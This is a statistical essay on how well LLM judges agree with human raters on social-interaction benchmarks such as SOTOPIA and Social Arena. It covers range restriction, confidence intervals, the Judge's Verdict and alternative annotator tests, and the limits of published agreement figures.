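Take a judge with an error of 1.5 points. On a mix of triumphs and disasters with a σₕ of 3, its correlation is 3 / √(9 + 2.25), or 0.89. On a set of mostly decent conversations with a σₕ of 1, it is 1 / √(1 + 2.25), or 0.55. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, and its mean absolute error stays the same. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. If u is the narrower spread divided by the wider one, the correlation r in the wide sample becomes

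r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

in the narrow one, provided that the judge's errors are the same size in both. With r at 0.89 and u at one third, this again gives 0.55.

When human scores barely vary, a low correlation can make a judge look useless. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), GPT-4o marked models' answers to Japanese school tests. For open-ended questions in the Japanese language test, the correlation between its marks and human marks across models was about zero. But there were only four such questions, and nearly all the models got about 25 percent right by human marking, so the result is weak evidence about the judge.

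Researchers can also widen the range of scores, deliberately or by accident. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 responses drawn evenly from the bottom, middle and top thirds of the judges' scores. The paper warns that this makes agreement look better than it would in an ordinary sample. Adding one very weak agent to a validation study also makes agreement look better, and leaving one out, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes it look worse. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the spread of the human scores.

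### How precise a correlation is

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between GPT-4 and human raters on goal completion. Suppose that such a figure comes from 180 independent items. Because correlations can't exceed 1, their sampling errors are lopsided, and the usual remedy is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For a correlation of 0.71, z is 0.887. Its standard error is 1 / √(n − 3), or 0.075, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from 0.740 to 1.034. These limits convert back to correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. A second judge that scored 0.75 on a similar sample would not be clearly better.

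Each SOTOPIA episode yields two goal scores, one per agent, so 180 episodes produce 360 pairs of judge and human scores. Putting 360 into the formula would narrow the interval to between 0.65 and 0.76, but the extra precision is mostly false because both agents' scores come from the same transcript, the same two raters, and usually a single response from the judge. If the judge misunderstands how a deal ended, it will probably misjudge both the buyer and the seller. If the two errors in an episode have correlation c, the 360 pairs are equivalent to roughly 360 / (1 + c) independent pairs, which is 240 when c is 0.5 and 180 when c is 1.

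A safer method is to resample whole episodes. A computer draws 180 episodes at random from the original 180, allowing repeats and keeping both agents' scores together, then recalculates the correlation. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If many episodes share a scenario, the computer should draw whole scenarios instead, because a judge may misread the same goal in every episode where it appears.

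Checking whether a judge favours one agent takes even more data, because each agent appears in only a fraction of the episodes. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* finds no significant difference in the judge's offset between eight experimental conditions. But it had only 21 images per condition, too few to detect a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. Several of the effects it reports are smaller than that.

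### The human-likeness test in Judge's Verdict

None of these measures comes with a threshold for sufficient agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on how much human raters differ. The study tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three expert annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer.

1. Correlate the judge's scores with the mean of the three annotators, and reject any judge below 0.80. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed.
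2. Calculate Cohen's kappa between the judge and each annotator, and average the three values.
3. Calculate kappa for each of the three pairs of annotators, and find the mean and standard deviation.
4. Subtract the human mean from the judge's average kappa and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is the judge's z-score.
5. Call the judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. There were 23 judges in the first group and 4 in the second.

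The second stage detects judges like the one with the two-point offset, which would pass the first stage with a perfect correlation. GPT-4o, for example, passed the first stage with a correlation of 0.818 but had a z-score of −1.55.

Passing the test supports only the claim that, on this kind of material, the judge agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other. A super-consistent judge, which agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other, does not necessarily have better judgment than people. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges may be more reliable or may be flattening legitimate differences of opinion, and their test can't distinguish between the two. The pattern arises easily. In the ceiling table, when raters correlate with each other at 0.50, an error-free judge correlates with a single rater at 0.71.

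The z-scores are unreliable because the standard deviation is estimated from only three values, one for each pair of annotators. Han and colleagues also say that the human baseline changes with the judge being tested, but their printed formula uses only the human pairs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical kappas, 0.728 and 0.730, but their z-scores were −1.55 and −2.73, which that formula can't produce.

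The thresholds would also work poorly for social interaction. Han and colleagues' annotators had a reference answer to check against and reached an average kappa of 0.801. If three raters of quarrels and apologies correlate at only 0.3, even an error-free judge will correlate at 0.75 with their mean rating and fail the first stage. The second stage could become too easy, because if the three pairs of raters have kappas of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a judge with an average kappa of 0.25 counts as human-like.

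### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a more practical question: would a research group do better to use the judge or to hire another rater? Their test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. For scores on a numerical scale, it works like this:

1. Set one rater aside. For each episode, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, using the root mean squared difference. Do the same for the rater who was set aside.
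2. Count the share of episodes on which the judge was at least as close as that rater, and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that judges are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
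4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for multiple testing.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of raters against whom the judge won. If it is at least half, the judge passes.

Suppose three raters give an episode 4, 6 and 7, and the judge gives it 6. When the first rater is set aside, the judge's root-mean-square distance from the other two raters is 0.71 points and the first rater's is 2.55, so the judge wins. When the second is set aside, the result is a tie because both gave a 6. When the third is set aside, the judge wins again, with a distance of 1.41 against the rater's 2.24. The judge does well because its score is near the middle of the raters' scores. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under this scoring, a judge that always returned the raters' mean would win or tie every comparison.

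The test catches constant offsets. If raters always stay within a point of each other, a judge that scores two points above their mean will lose every time. A judge can pass without being better than people. Suppose that, over 100 episodes, the judge is closer than each rater in 40, each rater is closer than the judge in 40, and they tie in 20. The judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 but fails with 0.1, because 100 episodes are too few to rule out a deficit of 0.1. A published pass therefore means little without the allowance and the number of episodes.

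Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten data sets, and the results depended on the quality being scored. In one set, experts had rated emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects. Every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four other aspects, often ones that called for more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context. Testing each dimension separately also shows where a judge passes only because most human scores are the same. In a set of summaries, 89 percent of the human scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B passed because it also gave mostly 5s, and a judge that always answered 5 would have passed too. On SOTOPIA's secret dimension, a judge that always returned 0 would probably pass as well. To address this, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to episodes with rare scores.

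SOTOPIA's existing ratings don't suit this test because each episode has two raters and each rater read only about ten episodes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version for crowdsourced data, where different people may rate different items, but every item still needs three ratings. A computer draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha (α), replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if replacing the ratings increases disagreement (1 − α) by less than a tenth in at least 95 percent of the rounds.

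Across 20 data sets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 when each used its best prompt. No judge passed on a data set about persuasion, where the three human raters had an alpha of 0.31. Replacing one of them with a judge lowered alpha to between 0.01 and 0.18.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the raters' own alpha is below 0.2. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. A judge can also pass against the raters as a whole but fail within a subgroup. On a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in all of them, and the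 other three failed among Latinx raters.

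## GPT-4 against human raters on SOTOPIA

Several papers that use a language model to score SOTOPIA episodes justify this with one test from the original 2023 study. Zhou and colleagues had a fixed version of GPT-4, gpt-4-0613, score the same episodes as their human raters. They set its temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0, and gave it the same questions and definitions as the raters. For each dimension, they calculated the Pearson correlation between GPT-4's scores and the averages of the raters' scores.

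| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | None given |

The squared correlation between GPT-4's scores and the raters' averages gives the share of variation in those averages that a straight-line prediction from GPT-4's scores accounts for. For agents played by models, that share is about half on goal completion, 11 percent on knowledge and 5 percent on secret. Part of the remaining variation is noise in the human ratings, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how strongly their raters' scores correlated with one another, so it's unclear how close GPT-4 came to the human ceiling.

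The correlations for models also pool three agents of very different ability. Some of the agreement on goal completion comes from the GPT-4 judge and the human raters both usually scoring Llama-2 lower than the GPT-4 agent. The correlation within a single agent's episodes could be lower.

### Why agreement differs between dimensions

Zhou and colleagues say little about why GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings much better on some dimensions than on others. They describe some dimensions as subjective and call GPT-4 "overly optimistic" about secrets and social rules. Most of the explanations below are inferences from the scoring instructions and the published averages.

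Goals are the easiest thing to check, because the judge has each goal in writing and the transcript often shows the outcome. A third of the 90 scenarios come from two older dialogue datasets, one about haggling over Craigslist listings and one about finding a mutual friend, so success often depends on a price or a name. *DEMO* (2024), a later dialogue benchmark, explains its own results similarly, suggesting that GPT-4o can judge about as well as people when there is an objective reference. Scoring goals still takes some discretion, because the raters' guidance gives 0 for a goal that the character failed to achieve but allows a positive score for effort or partial success.

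Money is also fairly easy to check, although someone has to decide how many points a benefit such as a free dinner is worth. Relationships are harder, but characters often show how they feel by the end, with thanks, a hug or an abrupt exit. This may be why GPT-4 reached 0.56 on relationships even though the human raters often chose different bins.

To score knowledge, a rater must judge in turn what the character learned, whether it was new to them, and whether it mattered. Character profiles seldom include enough information to judge the last two. In one example from the raters' guidance, a car buyer learns about the car's mileage, condition and maintenance, and a rater gives this a 10. According to the guidance, this score is too high, but it doesn't give the correct one.

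Believability depends partly on taste. The instructions tell the judge to look for excessive politeness "considering the context", and people differ on how much politeness is excessive. They can also differ on whether an anxious character would have made a joke.

On secret and social rules, the main problem is probably that violations were rare. Suppose that raters see a violation by 5 of 100 characters, and that every violation gets the same score. A judge that finds one of the five and wrongly flags one other character agrees with the raters on 95 of the 100, but its correlation with them is only 0.30. Finding one more violation would raise the correlation to 0.50. A figure like 0.33 or 0.22 can therefore depend on a few episodes. The rarity of violations also explains how these dimensions can have the raters' highest kappas and some of the judge's lowest correlations.

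The team tried Llama-2 as a judge in a pilot. The results table lists its correlations with human ratings on these two dimensions as "NaN", the usual output when a program can't calculate a number. That would happen if Llama-2 gave every character the same score, since a correlation needs variation in both sets of scores.

More recent work also finds few violations. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), agents based on Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra, among others, all average 0.00 for social rules over 240 conversations each. He et al. used a Qwen model to score their game episodes on SOTOPIA's dimensions and got 0 for social rules in almost every case, because the judge didn't count deception within a game as a violation. Their games involve plenty of deception, so the lack of violations is partly due to this definition.

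### A prompt that reversed the sign

Zhou and colleagues tried to help GPT-4 by describing what each range of scores meant on each scale. For relationship, for example, scores from −5 to −3 indicated a significant decline, with growing conflict or detachment. Goal completion stayed at 0.71, but believability fell from 0.45 to 0.35, secret from 0.22 to 0.03, and social rules from 0.33 to −0.59.

Zhou and colleagues describe the detailed prompt's overall effect as not significant and, if anything, slightly worse. That is fair for most dimensions but not for social rules, where the strongly negative correlation suggests that the judge became most lenient towards the characters that raters found worst. Rare violations can't explain this, because if two sets of scores are nearly all 0 and never go above it, there are too few low scores to produce a strongly negative correlation. The test may have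 used a small or unusual sample. GPT-4 may also have started writing the severity of a violation as a positive number, in which case the new prompt would have improved its judgement and only reversed the sign. Or the minus sign may be a misprint. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss the figure, and anyone who reuses the detailed prompt should look at the raw scores first.

### Where GPT-4 was too generous

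When GPT-4 disagreed with the raters' average, its score was more often higher than lower. Zhou and colleagues took the range from the lowest to the highest human score for each character on each dimension, grouped similar ranges, and compared each group with GPT-4's average score for that group. GPT-4's averages were often within the human range or very close to it on five dimensions, but often far above it on secret and social rules.

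The average scores for each agent show a different pattern. In this table, GPT-4's average comes first and the raters' second:

| Dimension | GPT-4 agents | GPT-3.5 agents | Llama-2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 / 7.30 | 6.45 / 5.19 | 5.38 / 4.27 |
| Believability | 9.28 / 7.63 | 9.15 / 6.80 | 8.10 / 4.28 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 / 3.11 | 3.40 / 2.45 | 3.11 / 1.78 |
| Relationship | 1.94 / 1.86 | 1.23 / 1.32 | 0.91 / 0.96 |
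| Financial and material benefits | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.12 |
| Secret | −0.14 / −0.27 | −0.08 / −0.18 | −0.14 / −0.37 |
| Social rules | −0.07 / −0.36 | −0.08 / −0.59 | −0.11 / −0.67 |

These averages come from different sets of episodes, so the gaps are only estimates of the judge offset. GPT-4's averages cover the full set of tasks and include conversations with MPT-30b-chat, which the human evaluation left out. Weak partners tended to lower other agents' scores, so excluding those conversations would probably raise GPT-4's averages and widen most of the gaps.

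Measured in points, GPT-4 overscored most on believability, where it rated Llama-2 agents almost 4 points higher than people did. Zhou and colleagues observed that Llama-2 often struggled to stay in character, move the conversation forward or respond to its partner. The human raters may have marked it down for this much more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's scores could still fall within the human range because the raters disagreed so much on believability. If one rater gives a 3 and the other a 9, a score of 9 is within their range but 3 points above their average.

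On social rules, the gap was at most about half a point, but only because violations were rare. GPT-4 deducted about a sixth as much as the human raters did on social rules, and roughly 40 to 50 percent as much on the secret dimension. For detecting bad behavior, this leniency matters more than the larger gap on believability, because most of the misconduct that people noticed didn't show up in GPT-4's scores.

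The GPT-4 judge still ranked the three agents in the same order as the raters on all seven dimensions, apart from a tie for last place on secret. This was true even on dimensions where its scores for individual episodes were barely related to theirs. Ranking only three agents is an easy test, though, and the judge and raters differed on the gaps between them. On goal completion, the raters scored GPT-4 agents 2.11 points higher than GPT-3.5 agents, while the judge scored them only 1.17 points higher.

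### What the 74 percent figure measures

Zhou and colleagues also report that more than 74 percent of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores. In their conference slides, they write that GPT-4 "aligns with humans' judgement 74% of the time" when it evaluates models. A score can be within one standard deviation of the human score and still be a different verdict, so readers would naturally misread the slides as claiming that GPT-4 and people reached the same verdict in three cases out of four. If the standard deviation of goal scores were 3 points, a 4 would count as aligned with a human score of 7.

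It also matters which standard deviation they used, and the paper doesn't specify this. There are three plausible readings:

- It could be the spread of the differences between GPT-4's scores and the raters'. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 68 percent of values are within one standard deviation of the mean, whether the judge is excellent or terrible, so 74 percent would tell us almost nothing about accuracy.
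- It could be the spread of human scores across episodes. If those scores were bell-shaped, a judge that ignored the transcript and always gave the average human score would also get about 68 percent.
- It could be the spread between the two raters of the same episode. This would be a much stricter test, because when the raters agree exactly, GPT-4 has to match them exactly too.

The 74 percent figure also pools all seven dimensions. On secret and social rules, GPT-4 and the human raters probably gave nearly all scores at or near 0, so they would agree almost automatically. If every score on those two dimensions counted as a match, GPT-4 would need to match only 64 percent of the scores on the other five to reach 74 percent overall.

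The slides do report that alignment was strong on some dimensions, weak on others and significantly worse for human behaviour, but one percentage is easier to remember and repeat than a table of correlations. *DEMO* reports a similar statistic for GPT-4o, with over 80 percent of scores within 1.5 standard deviations of the human scores. About 87 percent of the values in a normal distribution fall within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, so *DEMO*'s correlations, most of them above 0.7, are much better evidence of agreement.

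### Characters played by people

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 evaluates models better than it evaluates people, because its correlations with human raters "drop significantly" for people on every dimension except goal completion. But in their table, the correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42. The other four do fall, but only 42 of the rated episodes involved people. If these count as 42 independent pairs of scores, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.62 to 0.88 for goal completion, 0.04 to 0.58 for financial benefits and −0.12 to 0.47 for knowledge.

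By the same calculation, only the fall on financial benefits, from 0.62 to 0.34, is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.04). Across six dimensions, chance would produce at least one such result about a fifth of the time. The paper's significance tests give lower p-values, probably because they counted every character separately. The paper marks the 0.34 as significant at the 1 percent level, while 42 independent pairs would give a p-value of about 0.03.

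People played only scenarios from SOTOPIA's hard subset, while the conversations between models came from all 90 scenarios. Any real drop in agreement could therefore be due to the people, the harder scenarios or both.

The correlation for secret is missing because GPT-4 must have given every person a 0. Its average secret score for people was exactly 0, which is the maximum. The human raters gave people who talked to other people an average of −0.50, so they penalized leaks that GPT-4 didn't. On social rules, GPT-4 gave people who talked to GPT-4 agents an average of −0.60, much lower than its averages for models. Scores vary more when there are more violations, which may be why agreement on social rules was higher for people.

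GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than the human raters, except on goal completion. In these conversations, it gave GPT-4 agents a goal score of 4.85, compared with the raters' 5.25, and gave their human partners 5.95, compared with 6.53. Subtracting a fixed amount from GPT-4's goal scores, based on the averages for ordinary scenarios, would therefore have moved these scores further from the raters' scores.

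### How far the result reaches

The study supports at most the claim that gpt-4-0613, with this prompt, ordered goal completion scores for 2023 agents much as screened crowd workers did. Other judges from that time did far worse. Llama-2's scores correlated with the raters' at 0.24 on goal completion and 0.11 on relationship, and GPT-3.5 could not provide a meaningful evaluation, according to a footnote in a preprint version.

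GPT-4 also wrote the characters and scenarios it was judging, and it played some of the characters, so it sometimes scored its own conversations. A judge may find goals and secrets easier to interpret when it worded them itself, and if so, agreement with human raters would be lower on human-written scenarios. The study doesn't test this. A partial check would compare agreement on the 30 scenarios from older datasets, where GPT-4 mostly smoothed the wording of a fixed template, with agreement on the other 60, which it wrote more freely. The published correlations pool both kinds.

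The agents have also changed. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, GPT-4o averages 9.12 for goal completion and GPT-6 Astra 9.75, both near the top of the scale. Scores may therefore vary less, and this range restriction could lower the judge's correlation with human ratings. If goal scores varied half as much as in 2023 and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.45.

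The preprint, which appears to be the earlier text, recommends GPT-4 as a substitute for human judgement of models on "most" dimensions. The published version changes this to "some". Both versions recommend using GPT-4 to judge people only on goal completion.

### How later papers use the result

For *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and selected training conversations by their goal completion scores, because GPT-4 agreed most closely with human raters on that dimension. But they used the scores to choose among conversations on the same task, and a correlation pooled across tasks doesn't directly test how well GPT-4 does that. They also collected new human ratings of the trained agents and found that GPT-4 overestimated the agents' performance.

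Other papers extend the result to a different judge and to the overall score. In their work on adaptive social learning, Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o to score both goal completion and the average of all seven dimensions, saying that studies have validated its high correlation with human evaluations. One of the studies they cite is the 2023 study, which tested an older model and gives no correlation for the overall score. But they also had three people compare their agent with its rivals on goal completion, relationship and financial benefits, the three dimensions with the best support in the 2023 study, and their agent won on all of them.

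The overall score is especially suspect. In the 2023 averages, GPT-4's overall scores exceeded the human raters' by 0.50 points for GPT-4 agents, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 agents and 1.04 for Llama-2 agents. Believability accounted for about half of the excess. Because the excess was largest for the weakest agent, GPT-4's scores differed less between the three agents than the human ratings did.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the same study when choosing GPT-4o to judge *SAVOIR*, their method for training social agents. On hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, their agent scores 7.18 for goal completion and GPT-4o scores 6.97. In 2023, the GPT-4 judge's offset on goal completion was 0.32 points for GPT-4 agents and 1.26 for GPT-3.5 agents. If GPT-4o's offsets differ between agents by even a quarter as much, that difference could account for the whole 0.21-point lead. Feng and colleagues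 also report an evaluation by human experts, which doesn't depend on the 2023 correlations.

Jiang and colleagues depart furthest from the original test by using GPT-5-Chat to score all seven dimensions, including the two on which GPT-4 missed most of what people noticed. GPT-5-Chat may catch more, but we can't tell from the 2023 study.

*LIFELONG SOTOPIA* kept GPT-4 as its main judge and checked it against human labels on a new dimension, an extended version of believability made up of several pass-or-fail checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the team sampled 50 episodes in which the character had passed and 50 in which it had failed, shuffled them, and had one person label them all. This sampling guarantees enough failures to study, unlike SOTOPIA's random sample. But with only one human rater, GPT-4's agreement with the human can't be compared with agreement between humans.

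## Agreement on other social benchmarks and with newer judges

The judge in the 2023 SOTOPIA study was an early GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable, but they don't necessarily judge conversations more like people do. In studies from 2025 and 2026, agreement between newer judges and people ranges from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. This variation seems to depend much more on what the judge has to decide than on which model does the judging.

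### Choosing the better of two replies

The least favourable result for LLM judges comes from *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that ranks 15 language models by human votes. Each scenario briefly describes a scene and gives a few lines of dialogue that stop at an awkward moment. In one, two former colleagues, Alex and Jamie, meet in a café. Alex left to start a company, which has just raised money, while Jamie stayed and is now working weekends through a reorganisation. Jamie mentions answering emails at 2 a.m., and it is Alex's turn to speak. Two models each write Alex's private thoughts and a short reply. Annotators then choose one of four labels (A is better, B is better, both are good, both are poor) and explain their choice in writing.

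To test automated judges, the team drew a random sample and had three experts label and cross-check it, which left 152 comparisons. They call this set SocialArena-RewardBench. Four judges and a human baseline then labelled the same comparisons:

| Evaluator | Labels matching the experts' | Critiques matching the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.7% | 15.8% |
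| Kimi K2.5 | 44.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 42.8% | 25.0% |

A critique counts as a match if its F1 score against the experts' critique is at least 0.5. F1 combines the share of the judge's points that the experts also made with the share of the experts' points that the judge made, so a judge can score lower for being thorough. If the experts make two points and a judge makes the same two plus six other sensible ones, its F1 is 0.4 and its critique doesn't count as a match. The annotators had also studied expert-written examples, so they knew what sort of critique to write.

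Even so, the critiques suggest that the judges often had different reasons from the experts. GPT-5.4 chose the right label 67 times but matched only 31 critiques, so at least 36 of its correct labels came with a critique that didn't match.

### How much of the gap is real

The judges trail the human baseline by about 40 points, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. With 152 comparisons, a score of 44 percent has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 152), or about 4 points. The differences between the judges are too small to be meaningful, because the best and the worst are only three comparisons apart.

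Random guessing among the four labels would score 25 percent, but a judge that always answered B would score about 44 percent if the experts' labels have a similar mix to the votes in the full benchmark. There, 43.6 percent of votes went to B, 39.2 percent to A and 17.1 percent to the two kinds of tie. For a judge that used each label as often as the voters did, with the ties split evenly, a score of 44 percent would correspond to a kappa of about 0.13, compared with about 0.74 for the human baseline.

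The two kinds of tie make the task harder than a plain choice between replies. To tell "both are good" from "both are poor", a judge needs to know how good a reply must be to count as good, and the printed prompt doesn't specify this. Two evaluators who find the replies equally good are still counted as disagreeing if one labels both good and the other labels both poor. But if ties are as rare among the experts' labels as among the votes, they can't account for most of the errors. There would be about 26 ties, and a judge that got all of them wrong would still have matched the experts on only 65 to 68 of the other 126, or 52 to 54 percent. The judges may also have called many replies equally good when the experts preferred one. Wang and colleagues don't report how often each judge used each label, so we can't tell how often a judge picked the wrong winner.

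The judges also had less guidance than the annotators. Under their guidelines, annotators had to penalise invented facts and reject a compromise that solves the immediate problem but makes the character look weak and causes trouble later. The judges' printed prompt includes neither rule. It has one example, a couple's argument, and a note that other situations may call for other considerations. A judge that rewards Alex for a warm reply containing an invented memory of Jamie might therefore be following its instructions. Some of the gap may come from the prompt, and a fuller one might reduce it.

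The human baseline is the most doubtful number in the table. Wang and colleagues gave each comparison to one randomly chosen annotator, but they don't say whether that person could be one of the three experts who had set the label. If so, the annotator's own earlier vote would have helped decide the label. In the full benchmark, all three annotators agreed on 39.2 percent of samples and two of the three agreed on 52.5 percent, and the team discarded the rest. On average, a panel member therefore matched the majority on (39.2 + ⅔ × 52.5) / 91.7, or 81 percent, of the remaining samples, close to the baseline's 83.6 percent.

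An outsider would do worse. Suppose that a random annotator chooses label k on a given sample with probability pₖ. Write S₂, S₃ and S₄ for the averages, over all samples, of the sums of pₖ², pₖ³ and pₖ⁴. S₂ is how often two annotators agree, which is 0.567 here, and S₃ is how often three do, which is 0.392. A fourth annotator matches the majority of the first three on a share of the retained samples equal to

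(3S₃ − 2S₄) / 0.917

S₄ can't be smaller than S₃² / S₂, or 0.271, so this share is at most 69 percent. Against a baseline of 69 percent, the judges would trail by about 25 points, which is still far more than sampling error but much less than 40 points. However, the experts may have been more consistent than the ordinary annotators, or the cross-checking may have left clearer cases. In either case, 83.6 percent could be a fair baseline.

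Finally, the judges compared single replies, which Wang and colleagues chose because longer conversations cost more to annotate. A reply of one to three sentences has no outcome, so the judge must predict whether it would help, while a SOTOPIA judge can see how the conversation ended. The result is a reason for caution about using these models to judge tact, but it is little evidence about whether they can recognize an outcome, such as a buyer getting a chair for 84 dollars.

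RP-Bench, an informal and undated community benchmark, also found poor agreement on longer conversations. It collected 2,013 votes from 338 people on the quality of role-play with 20 models. The rank correlation between the voters' ranking of the models and the rankings from its automated judging methods ranged from −0.31 to −0.07. With only 20 models, even the −0.07 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.4. The voters and the judges may also have valued different things, since the project reports that voters' favourites were engaging while other models were better at following rules. This is weak evidence, but it makes a strong positive correlation unlikely for this kind of role-play.

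### Ticking off subgoals

At the other extreme, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, report kappas of 0.84 and 0.92 between a judge and human annotators. Their agents deal with a simulated customer, but the tasks are practical. One set covers airline bookings, and the other covers phone-style tools for things like messages, reminders and currency conversion. The team wrote a list of subgoals for each task in plain English, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent achieved a single subgoal. It repeats this several times, and the majority verdict counts.

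The two headline figures apply only to agents based on GPT-5. The team repeated the check with three other agents, and the full results vary more. The number of subgoals is in brackets:

| Agent | Kappa, airline tasks | Kappa, phone-style tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 (30) | 0.94 (35) |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 (42) | 0.92 (31) |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 (27) | 0.80 (32) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 (37) | 0.60 (40) |

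Each figure is based on nine or ten tasks, so a few verdicts can change it substantially. If an agent achieved 36 of 40 subgoals, three disagreements could lower kappa to about 0.6. The two lowest figures are for the agent that runs on the same model as the judge, but the samples are too small to tell whether this is a coincidence.

Two features of the check probably raised agreement. When annotators marked a case as ambiguous, Chong and colleagues counted it as agreement with the judge. They also describe the annotators as labelling each "subgoal prediction", which suggests that annotators may have seen the judge's verdict before giving their own. That could have biased them towards the judge's verdict. Still, neither feature is likely to explain most of the difference between these kappas and the 0.13 estimated for Social Arena.

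A checklist makes judging easier because whoever wrote it has already settled the hard questions. Instead of forming an opinion about whether an airline agent served its customer well, the judge can check the log to see whether the agent cancelled reservation K1NW8N. The writer of the list has decided that this cancellation matters, that it counts as much as any other subgoal, and that nothing off the list counts. The judge and the annotators both work from these decisions, so they can't disagree about them. High agreement therefore shows that the judge reads logs accurately, but not that the list describes good service.

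In SOTOPIA's antique chair scene, for example, a checklist might require the buyer to pay no more than 80 dollars, keep the spending limit private and treat the seller with respect. Almost everybody would agree on whether the buyer met the first item, but a buyer who paid 84 dollars would fail it, whereas a numerical score can give credit for coming close. The second item would need a rule for whether naming a limit during haggling counts as a leak. The third is as open to dispute as any relationship score. Chong and colleagues suggest extending their checklists to open-ended conversation in future work, and the success of that extension would depend mainly on items like the third.

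Some social behaviour can be judged with a checklist. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three judges from 2024 (versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo) definitions of 13 human-like behaviours and asked whether each was present in a chatbot's message. They counted a behaviour as present if at least two judges found it. The judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and sometimes better. For most behaviours, people confirmed over 85 percent of the cases that the judges flagged. This measure, called precision, doesn't account for behaviour that the judges missed. Matching the raters' agreement is also easier for rare behaviours, on which the raters' own alpha could be very low.

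*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring method between a checklist and SOTOPIA's goal score. Its 1,225 scenarios come from film and television scripts, and each character can have several goals, such as resolving a problem or building a relationship. The judge reads the whole conversation and answers yes or no for each goal. To choose judges, the team labelled 584 goal questions from 100 random episodes by hand and measured how often each model's answers matched the human labels. They picked GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, along with a majority vote of the three.

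This design is closer to SOTOPIA's than Chong and colleagues' is, because the judge must decide for itself what counts as having built a relationship. But the judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often characters achieved their goals. If they achieved 80 percent of them, a judge that always answered yes would be 80 percent accurate. The 584 questions also come from only 100 conversations, so misreading one conversation could produce about six wrong answers.

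### Numerical scores from newer judges

*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest recent equivalent of the 2023 correlations. The benchmark asks models to explain group behaviour, for example why a committee adopted a plan that every member privately disliked. GPT-5 scores the written explanations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with experts' reference answers. Expert annotators scored 100 of the explanations without seeing the judges' scores. GPT-5's scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.76, Qwen3-Max's at 0.71 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.68.

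GPT-5's correlation of 0.76 isn't clearly higher than the 0.71 GPT-4 reached on goal completion in 2023, because with 100 explanations its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.83. GPT-5's task was also easier in one way, since it had a reference answer to check against. But the explanations may have varied less in quality than SOTOPIA's agents, which would have lowered the correlation. Tang and colleagues don't report a human ceiling for these correlations, so we can't tell how much room for improvement was left.

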